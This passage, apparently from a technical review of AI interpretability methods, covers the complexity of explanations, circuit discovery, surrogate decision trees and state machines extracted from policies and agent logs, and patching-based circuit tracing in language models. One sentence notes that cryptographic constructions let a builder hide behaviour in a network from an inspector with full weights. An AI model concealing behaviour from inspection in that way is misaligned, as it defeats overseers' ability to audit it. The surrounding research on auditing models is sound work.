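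A probabilistic reason, which only has to make the decision likely (say 90 per cent of the time), can still be hard to find. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) cites a proof that finding even a subset-minimal one (one that contains no smaller reason) is NP-hard for a decision tree. Knowing more inputs can also make the decision less certain. The imaginary car brakes in five of its eight possible situations, but in only two of the four where it is going slowly. A tester who drops inputs one at a time may therefore find none that can be dropped alone, even though dropping two together would leave a valid reason.

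Accepting an approximate answer does not generally make the smallest-change question easy either. *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (Artelt, Olsen and Tierney, 2026) reviews earlier results on explanations of this type and proves that, under certain assumptions, they are also hard to approximate. The paper is meant for policymakers as well as researchers, since a regulation that requires such explanations may require what nobody can compute efficiently in every case.

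### Forests, additive models and removable inputs

A random forest decides by a vote among many decision trees. Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025) proved in *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* that explaining a forest's decision is harder than explaining a single tree's, and that it remains hard however small the trees are. Using fewer trees makes it easier. A tester can explain a forest by going through every combination of one ending from each tree and checking whether the endings are compatible. Three trees with 100 endings each give a million combinations, whereas a hundred trees with five endings each give about 8 × 10^69. For most questions, the running time is polynomial once the number of trees is fixed, so the researchers recommend a few deep trees over many shallow ones. Finding the smallest sufficient reason is an exception, because it is NP-hard even for one tree.

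Linear classifiers lose their advantage when two are combined. If one outputs yes when a weighted sum is at least 1,000 and the other outputs yes when the same sum is at most 1,000, they agree only when the sum is exactly 1,000. Finding an input on which they agree therefore means finding weights that add up to exactly 1,000, which is the NP-complete subset-sum problem. Bassan and colleagues used this problem to prove that finding the smallest change is NP-hard for two linear classifiers combined.

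Additive models score each input separately and add the scores. Practitioners usually consider these models readable because each score can be plotted against its input. Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz (2025), in *Additive Models Explained*, found that how hard the models are to explain depends on the inputs. If each input takes one of a few fixed values, a tester can compute every score at every value, and then find the smallest sufficient reason in polynomial time, even if neural networks produce the scores. With continuous inputs, the same problem is coNP-hard when neural networks produce the scores, but can still be solved in polynomial time when the scores are smooth curves called splines. Sorting a measurement into bands, as the tester of the gap controller had to do before using L*, can therefore also reduce the computation needed to explain a white-box model, although the explanation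 then covers only the banded version.

An engineer who wants to remove a sensor needs to know whether its input ever affects the decision. Banding the inputs makes this harder to check. For splines, the problem can be solved in polynomial time with continuous inputs but is coNP-complete with banded ones. *Less Is Harder Than More* (Simas, 2026), a single-author preprint, proves that checking whether one input is removable is coNP-complete when the auditor has only a compact network of logic gates, even if the system chooses between just two actions.

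Simas also audited a classifier of handwritten digits that divides each image into 16 blocks, each with one of four values. On 510 held-out images, eleven blocks were enough to reproduce every prediction. Across all 4.3 billion possible combinations of values, fifteen were necessary, so an engineer who trusted the held-out images would have removed four blocks that could affect a decision. Because the classifier was a decision tree, Simas could compare its endings directly instead of running it billions of times. An auditor given the same classifier as logic gates would first have to discover a similar structure. In this case, much of the advantage of knowing the design comes from having the description in a convenient form.

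### Finding a circuit inside a network

Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, asked similar questions about the neurons of a network instead of its inputs. They studied multilayer perceptrons, which are plain layered networks and also a component of the transformers used in large language models. They count any subset of neurons as a possible circuit, along with the connections between them. Their results depend on whether the circuit has to work only on known inputs or on every possible input:

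| Question | Known inputs | All possible inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Which small set of neurons reproduces the output on its own? (sufficient circuit) | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Which small set changes the output if the tester silences it, or fixes it at a given value? | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Which small set transfers the output for one input to others by patching? | NP-complete | NP-hard |
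| Which small set overlaps every sufficient circuit? (necessary circuit) | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Does the output survive the silencing of any k neurons from a given group? | coNP-complete | coNP-hard |
| Which neurons are active for one set of inputs but not for another? | polynomial | open |

The proof for sufficient circuits turns the clique puzzle into a network of four layers. A single input neuron activates one neuron for each person. Each pair of acquaintances has a neuron that is active only if both people's neurons are. A group of k people contains k(k − 1)/2 pairs, and the output is on if at least that many pair neurons are active.

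For k = 10, the tester looks for a circuit of at most 57 neurons that keeps the output on. The circuit needs the input, the output and 45 pair neurons, which leaves ten neurons for people. Ten people can form 45 pairs of acquaintances only if they all know one another, so finding the circuit means finding the clique. Every connection weight in this network is 0 or 1, and the tester can see exactly what each neuron does, but must still search for the right combination. Because clique is fixed-parameter hard, finding the circuit stays hard even when the circuit is small and the network has only four layers, one input and one output.

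Adolfi and colleagues also ruled out several kinds of approximation. For example, no polynomial-time method can guarantee finding a sufficient circuit whose size is within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest. For necessary circuits, no such method can guarantee a set within any fixed multiple of the smallest, such as ten times. A tester can find necessary circuits by brute force if the network is tiny, but a network of 20 neurons may require about a trillion comparisons between subsets. The robustness question in the table is more manageable, since the exponential part of the running time depends only on the size of the group the tester wants to check.

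The search is easier when the circuit only has to work on known inputs, because the tester can check a candidate by running it on them. The tester can also translate the search into a standard logic problem called SAT, which existing solvers often handle well in practice. When the circuit must work on all inputs, checking even one candidate may require another search. Adolfi and colleagues think this partly explains why some published circuits look faithful on test data but fail on other inputs.

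The quasi-minimal circuit is an alternative that takes little computation to find. It reproduces the output and contains at least one neuron known to be indispensable to it. To find that neuron, the tester lists the neurons in any order and imagines silencing them one after another. The output is right with none silenced and wrong with all of them silenced, so at some point silencing one more neuron must make it wrong. The tester silences the first half of the list. If the output is still right, that point is in the second half; otherwise, there is one in the first. The tester keeps halving the range until one neuron is left. This takes about 10 checks for a list of 1,000 neurons and about 20 for a million. The output may go wrong and right again several times along the list, but the search still finds one place where it goes wrong.

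A quasi-minimal circuit may contain many unnecessary neurons. Suppose the output depends on only one neuron out of 1,000, and that neuron is third on the list. The search silences the first two neurons and returns the remaining 998, of which 997 are unnecessary. Searching in another order could give a much smaller circuit, and the researchers suggest using the network's weights and gradients to choose the order. Dropping further neurons one at a time would not guarantee a minimal circuit, because two neurons can have opposite effects, so that silencing either one changes the output but silencing both does not. It is still not known whether a polynomial-time method can always find a minimal circuit of unrestricted size, even for a single known input.

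Adolfi and colleagues believe that a popular automated method is well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits. The method tests components one at a time and removes each one if doing so has little effect on behaviour. It runs in polynomial time, so it can't be expected to solve the NP-hard problems in general. They think this would explain both its successes and its tendency to return circuits with unnecessary parts.

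### Whether the proofs show that understanding is harder than building

NP-hardness describes the worst case, and building a network is hard in the worst case too. *Training a 3-Node Neural Network is NP-Complete* (Blum and Rivest, 1988) proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether a network of three neurons can fit a given set of training examples. Engineers nevertheless train networks with billions of weights, because they seldom need a perfect fit, they can add neurons if the network is too small, and their data does not resemble the contrived examples in the proof. The 1988 theorem was a poor guide to whether large networks could be trained, and the theorems about circuits may be equally poor guides to what analysts can do.

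Training Blum and Rivest's network and finding a circuit that works on a set of known inputs are both NP-complete. This is the fair comparison, because their network only has to be right on a list of examples. Finding a circuit that works on all inputs is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, a level above training, but a designer who had to guarantee the right output on every possible input would also face a search just to check each candidate.

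Adolfi and colleagues argue that worst-case analysis is justified because so little is known about which interpretability problems are easy. They accept that trained networks might have some internal structure that makes circuits easy to find, but say the evidence so far is against it. Most of that evidence comes from experiments in which existing methods gave inconsistent or unfaithful circuits. These failures could arise because the problem is intractable in practice or because the methods are immature. Redundancy could make circuits easier to find, since a search is more likely to succeed when many circuits produce the same behaviour, but the tester would then have to choose between several competing explanations.

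The clique network illustrates the asymmetry better than the label "NP-hard" does. An engineer who started with ten mutual acquaintances and added everyone else around them would already know where the circuit was, while a tester with the finished weights would have to look for it. The proof shows that some networks are hard to search, but not that networks built this way are. Cryptographic constructions, however, show that a builder can hide behaviour in some networks from an inspector who has all the weights.

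None of the proofs above shows that understanding ordinary networks is harder than building them. Researchers would need an average-case proof that, for networks produced by standard training on realistic data, the computation needed to find a circuit of a given quality grows faster with network size than the computation needed for training. They could also compare the two directly by training networks of increasing size on one task and recording how much time each takes to train and to explain. The result would depend heavily on what they accepted as an explanation, since finding a quasi-minimal circuit takes only a few runs of the network, while finding the smallest one may take an exponentially long search.

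## Experiments that replace a learned policy with readable rules

Analysts can avoid searching for a circuit if they give up on explaining the network's mechanism and build a surrogate that only imitates its decisions. They choose some inputs, record the system's decision on each, and fit a decision tree or a state machine to the records. Then they look for inputs on which the surrogate and the system differ, add those to the records, and fit again. This often takes few resources for small systems, though it is debatable whether the analysts have discovered the system's decision model or built another one.

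### Growing a decision tree from queries

An ordinary decision-tree algorithm repeatedly splits a fixed set of examples, so few are left for choosing the lowest questions in the tree. Craven and Shavlik (1996), in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, removed this shortage with an algorithm called TREPAN, which generates new inputs that match all the earlier answers on a branch and uses the network to classify them. In their experiments, TREPAN used at least 1,000 inputs to choose each question.

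TREPAN extends the branch with the highest score first. The score is the share of inputs that reach the branch multiplied by the share of those inputs on which the tree and the network disagree. A branch that receives 20 per cent of inputs and disagrees with the network on 10 per cent of them scores 0.02, so TREPAN extends it before a branch that receives 2 per cent and disagrees on half of them, which scores 0.01.

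Craven and Shavlik tried TREPAN on four data sets and compared it with C4.5, a standard algorithm that grows trees directly from the data:

| Data set | Network accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN fidelity | Questions in TREPAN tree | Questions in C4.5 tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 81.8% | 71.0% | 94.1% | 11.8 | 17.5 |
| DNA promoters | 90.6% | 87.6% | 84.4% | 85.7% | 9.2 | 11.2 |
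| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 91.4% | 90.3% | 92.4% | 10.0 | 155.0 |
| Congressional votes | 92.2% | 90.8% | 89.2% | 95.9% | 11.2 | 20.1 |

The extracted trees were more accurate than the C4.5 trees and smaller, although a single question in a TREPAN tree can combine several conditions, such as "at least two of these three". On the promoter data, the tree matched the correct answers more often than it matched the network's answers, even though it was meant to describe the network. Craven and Shavlik capped the trees at 15 questions and judged their comprehensibility by size, without asking people to read them.

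### Imitating a policy that acts

A policy is a rule for choosing an action in every state, and each action affects which states come next, whereas a classifier handles each case separately. If a decision tree trained on recorded trips from a driving policy drifts slightly towards the kerb, it soon reaches positions that the original policy never visited, so it has no examples for them. The DAgger algorithm addresses this by letting the tree drive, recording what the original policy would have done in the states the tree reached, and refitting the tree with those actions included.

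*Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) introduced VIPER, an algorithm that improves on DAgger. It is meant for policies that a neural network has learned by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a numerical reward. Many such networks also estimate the total reward that will follow each possible action in a given state. The difference between the estimates for the best and worst actions indicates how much reward a mistake in that state could lose. VIPER picks training examples in proportion to this difference, so more of the tree's questions deal with critical states.

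On the video game Pong, with the screen reduced to seven numbers, VIPER ran 80 rounds of ten recorded games each. The resulting tree had 769 nodes, counting both questions and endings, and matched the network's perfect score of 21. DAgger needed 7,967 nodes for the same score. A simplified version of Pong took only 31 nodes, and balancing a pole on a moving cart took three, which is a single question and its two endings. A simulated running robot was much harder. Its tree had 9,757 nodes and still earned about 4 per cent less reward than the network.

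A tree with 9,757 nodes is too large for a person to read, an objection that *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) makes to VIPER's larger trees. A computer can always list the questions that led to an action, but a person can't work through a tree that size to predict one. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) adds that VIPER's trees are not the smallest possible for their performance. Trees in more recent work are still large. In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026), each agent's tree has about 1,800 questions when paths are limited to 15 questions, and about 4,200 when the limit is 20. In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, Ringer and Tokic (2026) simplify such trees one edit at a time. They rerun the policy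 after each edit and keep the edit only if a statistical test indicates that performance has not become meaningfully worse.

*Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025) reports one of the few experiments with human readers. Thirty people trained in reinforcement learning worked out which action an extracted tree would choose in situations from the game Ms. Pac-Man. This measures whether people can follow the tree, not whether the tree explains the policy. The tree had outperformed the policy it was supposed to imitate, so the two were presumably making different decisions.

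### State machines from networks and from logs

A decision tree has no memory. For systems that need memory, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, used L* with a trained recurrent network as the teacher. A recurrent network reads a sequence one symbol at a time and stores information about earlier symbols in a list of numbers called its state vector. The researchers answered membership queries by running the network.

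Equivalence queries required white-box access. The researchers divided the network's possible state vectors into regions and treated each region as one state, which gave them a rough state machine to compare with the hypothesis from L*. When the two machines disagreed about a sequence, they ran the network on it. Either the hypothesis was wrong and they had a counterexample, or one region contained vectors that led to different decisions and they split it.

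The method was tested on networks trained to recognise patterns whose state machines were already known. For seven standard patterns with at most five states, it recovered each correct machine in under two seconds. In 54 experiments with randomly generated machines and a 30-second limit, it recovered 36 exactly.

Another network had learned to recognise balanced brackets. No finite state machine can do this for unlimited nesting, but each counterexample let L* handle one more level. In 400 seconds the guided search reached depth eight, whereas random sampling reached depth two. The guided search also found an unbalanced sequence that the network accepted, although the network had made no mistakes on about 44,600 training examples.

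A network trained on simple email addresses correctly classified all 40,000 training examples and 2,000 test examples. The guided search soon found that the network also accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign. Random sampling found no such error in 400 seconds. However, the researchers never obtained a usable state machine for this network, as the best candidate had 134 states and did little better than chance on the training data. When a network has learned something messier than its designers intended, the method is better at revealing this than at describing what the network learned.

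Analysts of language-model agents, which carry out tasks in many steps by calling software tools, often start from logs instead of queries. *Extending AALpy with Passive Learning* (von Berg and Aichernig, 2025) describes the usual approach, in which the analyst builds a tree with a separate state for each sequence of steps that begins a recorded run, then merges pairs of states unless the log shows that they behave differently. One of the paper's examples is a car alarm that sounds if someone opens a door while the car is locked. If nobody in the log ever does that, nothing in the log distinguishes "locked" from "unlocked", and the analyst will merge them. With L*, the analyst could have tested what happens when a door is opened while the car is locked.

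In *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026), Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues applied a simpler kind of merging to twelve public collections of agent logs, including logs of coding, web browsing and customer service. They labelled each step with an activity, such as "search" or "edit", and merged all states that followed the same activity. The resulting machines had 7 to 43 states and could replay at least 99.7 per cent of the steps in logs that were not used to build them.

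The machine is small because the construction always gives one state per activity plus a starting state. For the lockout controller, it would also give a small machine, but that machine would be wrong. If the activities are a press that leaves the light on, a press that leaves it off, and a brake, the machine has four states and can replay any log. It is in the same state after one brake as after three, so it contains no lockout. Cho and colleagues say that they recover the pattern of observed steps, and that nobody can identify the process that generated those steps from such logs alone.

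Their machines are still useful for prediction. On web-browsing logs, a language model guessed the agent's next activity correctly 81.2 per cent of the time when given the machine's probabilities, and 65.5 per cent when given workflows taken from successful runs. Whether a machine could replay a log did not predict whether the agent would fail at its task, but measures of how unusual the agent's steps were predicted failure well on some collections. A single machine built from the logs of four language models could replay each model's logs perfectly. Cho and colleagues take this as evidence that the tools and tasks shape the sequence of activities more than the choice of model does. It also shows that this type of surrogate leaves out much of how a model decides, since four different models are unlikely to decide in the same way.

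*ATLAS* (Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci and colleagues, 2026) preserves more history. It records 20 runs of an agent on one task, uses a language model to sort the agent's actions and their results into categories, and merges states only if what follows them is similar. The resulting model of the agent gives the probability of each next step. In one example, it showed that the agent usually kept exploring after it had everything it needed to finish. The researchers say they don't know exactly why.

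### How the choice of inputs saves queries

An analyst who can choose inputs may need far fewer of them. Suppose the analyst wants to find the gap at which the gap controller starts braking, and knows it is between 0 and 4 seconds. The analyst resets the controller to cruising before each query and first tries 2 seconds. The controller holds speed, so the threshold is below 2, and the next query is 1 second. Each query halves the remaining range, so ten queries reduce it to 1/1,024 of its original width, or about 0.004 seconds. A uniform grid of the same precision would take about a thousand queries.

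Bisection assumes there is only one threshold. If a fault also made the controller brake at gaps between 2.5 and 2.6 seconds, the tester would discard that range after the first query and never return to it.

The saving also matters less as more measurements affect the decision. If the threshold depends on the car's speed, the tester has to repeat the bisection at each speed, which takes 1,000 queries for 100 speeds. Adding road grip, slope and the speed of the car ahead, with 100 values each, raises the total to a billion. A full grid would take about 100 billion, so bisection still saves a factor of 100, but it shortens the search along only one of five dimensions. In high dimensions, most of the saving comes from assumptions about the boundary between braking and holding. For example, if the tester knew that the boundary was flat, five points on it would fix its position, and finding them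 would take 50 queries.

Researchers who test autonomous vehicles in simulation assume that the boundary between safe and unsafe scenarios is fairly smooth, and learn its shape as they test. They run some scenarios, fit a fast surrogate model that predicts the safety margin, test next where the predicted margin is near zero or very uncertain, and refit the model. Measuring the margin helps more than recording only a pass or fail. For example, if the car stops 3 metres short of an obstacle in one test and 1 metre short with half a second less warning, a straight line through these results predicts contact with another quarter of a second less, and the tester can try that next. *Efficient Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles via Adaptive Search over Crash-Derived Scenarios* (2025) cites a method that follows the slope of such a surrogate towards the boundary. *Intelligent Resilience Testing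 for Decision-Making Agents with Dual-Mode Surrogate Adaptation* (2025) draws on related work on adaptive testing.

Adaptive search can still miss an isolated cluster of failures. The share of its tests that fail is also not the failure rate in service, because the tester has deliberately looked for failures. Some methods correct for this by weighting each result by how common its scenario is in service, but that distribution may not be known. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) compares testing on selected high-risk scenarios with accumulating miles on the road, and finds that neither is better in all conditions.

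*Approximate Optimal Active Learning of Decision Trees* (Huang and Jin, 2025) applies bisection to whole decision trees. The program starts with every full tree of a known depth. With three yes-or-no inputs and two questions on each path, there are 432 such trees. For each input combination not yet tried, the program estimates how many of the remaining trees would answer yes and how many would answer no, then queries the combination with the most even split. When the estimated number of remaining trees stops falling, the program uses a logic solver to check whether any two of them ever give different decisions. If none do, it can return any of them.

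In their worked example, the number of candidates fell from 432 to 216, 108, 72, 35, 17, 9 and finally 1. That took seven queries out of a possible eight. The larger benchmarks saved more:

| Yes-or-no inputs | Questions per path | Candidate trees | Queries if each one halves the candidates | Queries used | Possible input combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 1,024 | 10 | 8 | 16 |
| 4 | 3 | 4.2 million | 22 | 12 | 16 |
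| 5 | 2 | 2,000 | 11 | 9 | 32 |
| 5 | 3 | 20 million | 24 | 20 | 32 |
| 5 | 4 | 2 × 10^15 | 51 | 26 | 32 |

If every query ruled out half of the candidate trees, the number of queries needed would be the base-2 logarithm of the number of candidates. This is the theoretical argument for the method, but Huang and Jin acknowledge that they have no worst-case bound on queries. If a tree outputs yes for only one combination of inputs, as a combination lock does, no choice of queries can reliably split the candidates evenly. The logarithm can also be too high to be a useful estimate. For the largest benchmark it gives 51 queries, while trying every combination takes only 32, because it counts trees separately even if they always give the same decisions.

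Choosing a single query took up to about 4,000 seconds in the largest benchmark. That might be worthwhile if each query used up a physical prototype, but not for a program that runs in milliseconds. The method also assumes that the system's answers contain no errors. The experiments used at most five inputs, so they give little evidence of how the method would perform on a real controller.

### How fidelity misleads

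Researchers usually judge a surrogate by its fidelity on held-out inputs. Suppose a driving policy brakes in 200 emergency states out of 10,000 and holds speed in the rest. A surrogate that never brakes would have a fidelity of 98 per cent. A tree that agrees with the policy on 9,900 states has a fidelity of 99 per cent, but if all 100 errors are among the emergencies, its fidelity there is only 50 per cent.

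TREPAN would give correcting this tree low priority, because a branch containing only the emergencies would score 0.01. In a more extreme case from *ReShap* (2026), one learning algorithm's recorded play on each of two video games contained only one action, so the researchers left out one type of surrogate. A surrogate that always chose that action would have had perfect fidelity on those records.

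Bastani and colleagues proved that a surrogate with higher fidelity to the policy can earn much less reward. In their example, with numbers added here for illustration, a policy walks left along a corridor and takes a door just before the end, for a reward of 99. A surrogate that always walks left agrees with the policy everywhere except at the door, which it misses, so it gets nothing. Another surrogate always walks right and disagrees with the policy at almost every step, but earns 98.5 at the other end. VIPER addresses this problem by giving an error at the door more weight than an error elsewhere. However, the weighting depends on the network's estimates of future reward, and on a reward that reflects what the tester cares about.

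A surrogate with high fidelity on recorded states can also have faults that appear only when it takes control. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026), a tree imitated a network that balanced a pendulum with smooth forces. The tree's outputs rose and fell with the network's on recorded states, but switched rapidly between extremes when the tree controlled the pendulum. The gap controller's middle band is there to prevent similar flickering in the brakes.

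A tester can report fidelity separately for emergencies and other important situations, and measure it on the states the surrogate reaches as well as those the original reaches. Separate reporting requires knowing which situations are important, so poor fidelity in a rare situation that nobody has thought of will still barely affect the average.

### Using the surrogate in place of the original

A surrogate that matches the policy on every test can still make its decisions for different reasons, like the two imaginary networks for the gap controller. For example, the policy might brake because the gap is short, while the surrogate brakes because the brake lights ahead are on. When the car ahead has a broken brake light, the policy will brake but the surrogate won't, and an engineer who had relied on the surrogate would look for the fault in the wrong place.

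A proof about a surrogate doesn't carry over to the system it imitates, as the simplified Pong experiment shows. Bastani and colleagues used a logic solver to check whether their 31-node tree could ever lose, and found that it could. When the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle sometimes oscillated and missed. The original network did not have this fault, but the researchers had no way of knowing whether it had others.

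Their answer is to deploy the tree instead of the network, so nobody needs to know whether the two make decisions the same way. They added one question at the top of the tree to correct the faulty move, ran the solver again, and proved that the repaired tree never loses. Each check took less than five seconds. Trees are also much faster to check than networks. For the full game of Pong, it took under three seconds to calculate how far a state could change before the tree changed its action. For a comparable network, a leading tool took between 12 and 649 seconds to make a less precise calculation at each of four states, and ran out of time after an hour on a fifth.

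The reply works only if a tree can perform the task well. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) points out that when a tree approximates the original policy badly, the extracted policy performs badly. Proofs about behaviour over time also need a model of the system's surroundings. The researchers who extracted the 769-node Pong tree had no such model for the full game, so they could not prove that the tree wins. Their safety proof for the cart and pole covers only ten time steps of a simplified version of the physics. Where a readable replacement performs well enough, it is fair to ask why anyone should keep the network. This is close to Cynthia Rudin's argument for building readable models from the start.

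A surrogate can also guide tests of the original policy without being faithful to it. *ORCAID* (2026) extracts rules from a policy, mirrors each one (turning a rule for one side into a rule for the other) and forces the policy to obey the mirrored rule. If the policy then does better, the tester has found a weakness. The evidence comes from running the real policy, so a poor surrogate wastes tests but can't create a false finding of this type.

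Readable rules can't replace a language-model agent. A state machine with 43 states can predict that the agent's next step will be an edit, but it can't write the edit. Anyone who needs the reasons behind that edit has to get them from the agent itself.

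## Experiments that trace decisions inside a neural network

A tester with white-box access can change something inside a network while it processes an input and see whether the decision changes. The usual method is patching, which replaces some of the network's internal activity with activity produced by a different input. Finding an approximate circuit this way now takes only a few runs of the network. Finding a circuit with a guarantee takes much longer. Researchers needed about 50 minutes per circuit on an image classifier with 72 parts.

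### Patching one decision

GPT-2 Small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, completes the sentence "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17, such as 18. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) uses this as an example of how researchers trace a decision. For comparison, the researchers write a second sentence in which the first year ends in 01, so almost any two-digit ending would make sense. They measure the decision as the total probability of endings above 17 minus the total probability of all other two-digit endings.

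The experiment runs the network three times. The first run uses the original sentence and might give a difference of 0.80 (the numbers here are invented). The second uses the altered sentence, and the researchers store the activity of every component. The third uses the original sentence, but the researchers overwrite one component's activity with its stored value. If the difference falls to 0.35, the component has an effect of 0.45. If it stays at 0.80, either nothing the component computed about the year mattered to this decision, or something else in the network compensated for the change.

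The choice of altered sentence limits what the experiment can find. Both sentences call for two digits, so any component that makes the network produce digits instead of a word does the same thing in both. Patching that component has no effect, so the resulting circuit can explain why the network picks a number above 17 but not why it produces a number at all.

The components of a transformer are mostly attention heads, which move information from earlier words to later ones, and multilayer perceptrons, which process the information at each word. Each component can affect every component in later layers, so GPT-2 Small has about 32,000 connections. Researchers can patch a single connection by changing only what one component passes to one other. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of this field, defines a connection's effect for a given input as M(normal run) − M(run with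 that connection patched), where M is the chosen measure.

### What each search method costs

Conmy and colleagues automated the search with an algorithm called ACDC. It starts at the output and works backwards, patching each incoming connection in turn and running the network. If the output changes by less than a set threshold, the connection stays patched for the rest of the search; otherwise it becomes part of the circuit. On the sentences about years, the resulting circuit had 68 connections, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand.

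Each test takes one forward pass, a run of the network from input to output, so the search may need about 32,000 passes for every prompt. Because ACDC tests each connection once, the number of passes grows roughly with the square of the number of components. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, overstate this growth as exponential. Larger models still need many passes. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, counts over 79,000 connections in Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with two billion weights.

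Attribution patching, the method that Syed and colleagues applied to connections, estimates all the effects at once. It needs one forward pass on each of the two sentences and one backward pass, the calculation used in training to find gradients. The gradient for an internal value is the rate at which the measure changes when that value changes slightly. The estimated effect of a patch is this gradient multiplied by the altered activity minus the original activity. If the activity is 2 on the original sentence and 5 on the altered one, and the gradient is −0.1, the estimated change in the measure is −0.1 × (5 − 2) = −0.3.

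This prediction assumes that the effect keeps changing at the rate measured at a single point, so it is wrong if the effect levels off. Syed and colleagues compared the estimates with real patching in a small model that completes descriptions of Python functions. The estimates explained only 27 per cent of the variation in the real effects and tended to be about twice as large as those effects.

Even so, on two of three tasks, attribution patching came closer than ACDC to matching circuits that people had found by hand. It may do well because it only has to rank the connections, and a ranking can stay accurate despite large errors in the estimates. The hand-found circuits are imperfect, as Syed and colleagues acknowledge, so a closer match is not necessarily a better explanation. They recommend using attribution patching to discard most of the connections and then running ACDC on the rest.

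Attribution patching also restricts the choice of measure. ACDC normally uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the patched network's output probabilities are from the original ones. With nothing patched, this divergence is at its minimum of zero, so its gradient is also zero, and attribution patching would give every connection an effect of zero.

EAP-ig, a variant by Michael Hanna and colleagues, reduces the straight-line error with integrated gradients. It averages the gradient at several points between the two inputs. If the gradient in the example above were −0.1 at the start, −0.05 halfway and 0 at the end, the average would be −0.05 and the predicted change −0.15. Each point requires another forward and backward pass.

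*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Yin, Wei and colleagues, 2026) presents CircuitLasso, a method that finds circuits without patching. It records the network's activity at a number of locations while the network processes many prompts, then uses regression to predict the activity at each location as a weighted sum of the activity at all earlier ones. A penalty on the size of the weights pushes most of them to zero, and the remaining connections form the circuit.

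The cost of the regression follows from the number of weights. Suppose there are L locations with d values each. The second location has one predecessor, the third has two, and so on, and each pair of locations needs d² weights, which makes L(L − 1)d²/2 in total. Every step of the fitting uses all M recorded prompts, and the number of steps needed to come within ε of the best fit grows in proportion to 1/√ε. The total cost is therefore proportional to

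M L(L − 1) d² / (2√ε).

For GPT-2 Small, with d = 768 and two locations in each of its 12 layers, the regression has about 163 million weights, more than the network itself. The table compares the methods on this network, for one pair of original and altered prompts:

| Method | Forward passes | Backward passes | Other work |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | up to about 32,000 | 0 | very little |
| Attribution patching | 2 | 1 | very little |
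| EAP-ig with five points | about 7 | 5 | very little |
| CircuitLasso | 2 | 0 | the regression |

Yin and colleagues count the passes differently. They count two forward passes and one backward pass for EAP-ig, the same as for plain attribution patching. For their own method, CircuitLasso, they count one forward pass per prompt, but in their experiments they ran it on both the original and altered prompts. CircuitLasso therefore avoids the backward passes, each of which takes about as long as two forward passes, but adds the regression.

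Whether this saves computation overall depends on prompt length, because passes take longer on long prompts and the regression does not. Yin and colleagues derive a condition under which their method is guaranteed to need less computation. With the GPT-2 Small figures above and ε = 0.0001, the prompts must be longer than about 32 tokens (words or pieces of words) to meet it. The sentence about the war is much shorter. Doubling the number of locations would roughly quadruple the required length.

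The regression is most useful when there are too many possible connections to patch one at a time. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so researchers train a separate network, called a sparse autoencoder, to represent a layer's activity as a larger set of features that are easier to interpret. Yin and colleagues used autoencoders for GPT-2 Small that produce 32,768 features per layer, so two neighbouring layers have about a billion possible connections between them.

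A regression can't distinguish a feature that influences another from one that merely tends to be active on the same prompts. For example, Yin and colleagues' circuit for judging whether sentences are grammatical linked a feature for hunger and thirst to a feature in the next layer for words ending in "-self". They attributed the link to their data, in which the two sometimes occur together, as in "He said that himself was hungry". A tester could check a suspicious link by patching it, which takes only a few runs once the regression has narrowed down the candidates.

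Yin and colleagues also used the method to repair a classifier that predicted people's professions from their biographies, using the internal activity of Gemma-2-9B. The classifier had learned to rely on gender because gender and profession were strongly correlated in its training data. Its accuracy was 70.8 per cent on balanced data and 23.4 per cent on the group it classified least accurately. The researchers ranked the features by regression, picked out those related to gender, set them to zero and retrained the classifier, which raised the two figures to 96.9 and 91.5 per cent. This took 125 seconds of computing. A method that uses patching did about as well but took 1,056 seconds. Neither time includes interpreting features by hand. A third method, which traces no circuit, reached 94.7 and 91.5 per cent, so the repair is weak evidence for the value of tracing.

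### Scores where the answer is known

Researchers can score these methods properly only on networks whose circuits they already know. Tracr can produce such networks by compiling programs into transformer weights, so that the circuit follows from the source code. Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC on two Tracr networks, one that reverses a list and one that computes, at each position in a sequence of letters, the share so far that are "x". ACDC recovered both circuits perfectly at any threshold when it patched with zeros, but did poorly when it patched with activity from altered inputs.

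Conmy and colleagues prefer the altered-input method for ordinary models, because using zeros can put a network into a state that it would never reach by itself. A tester who knows that a network was compiled could choose zeros for it, but no comparable rule exists for a trained network.

InterpBench, a collection of 86 small transformers, is meant to be more realistic. Its makers trained each network to perform a task through a circuit they had chosen in advance, so the weights come from training but the answer is known. Yin and colleagues tested three methods on its 16 main synthetic cases. The last row of the table, added here for comparison, gives the score for reporting no connections at all:

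| Method | Errors per circuit | Reported connections that are real | Real connections found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 3.08 | 51% | 30% |
| EAP-ig | 2.19 | 85% | 49% |
| CircuitLasso | 2.34 | 71% | 40% |
| Empty circuit | 3.31 | – | 0% |

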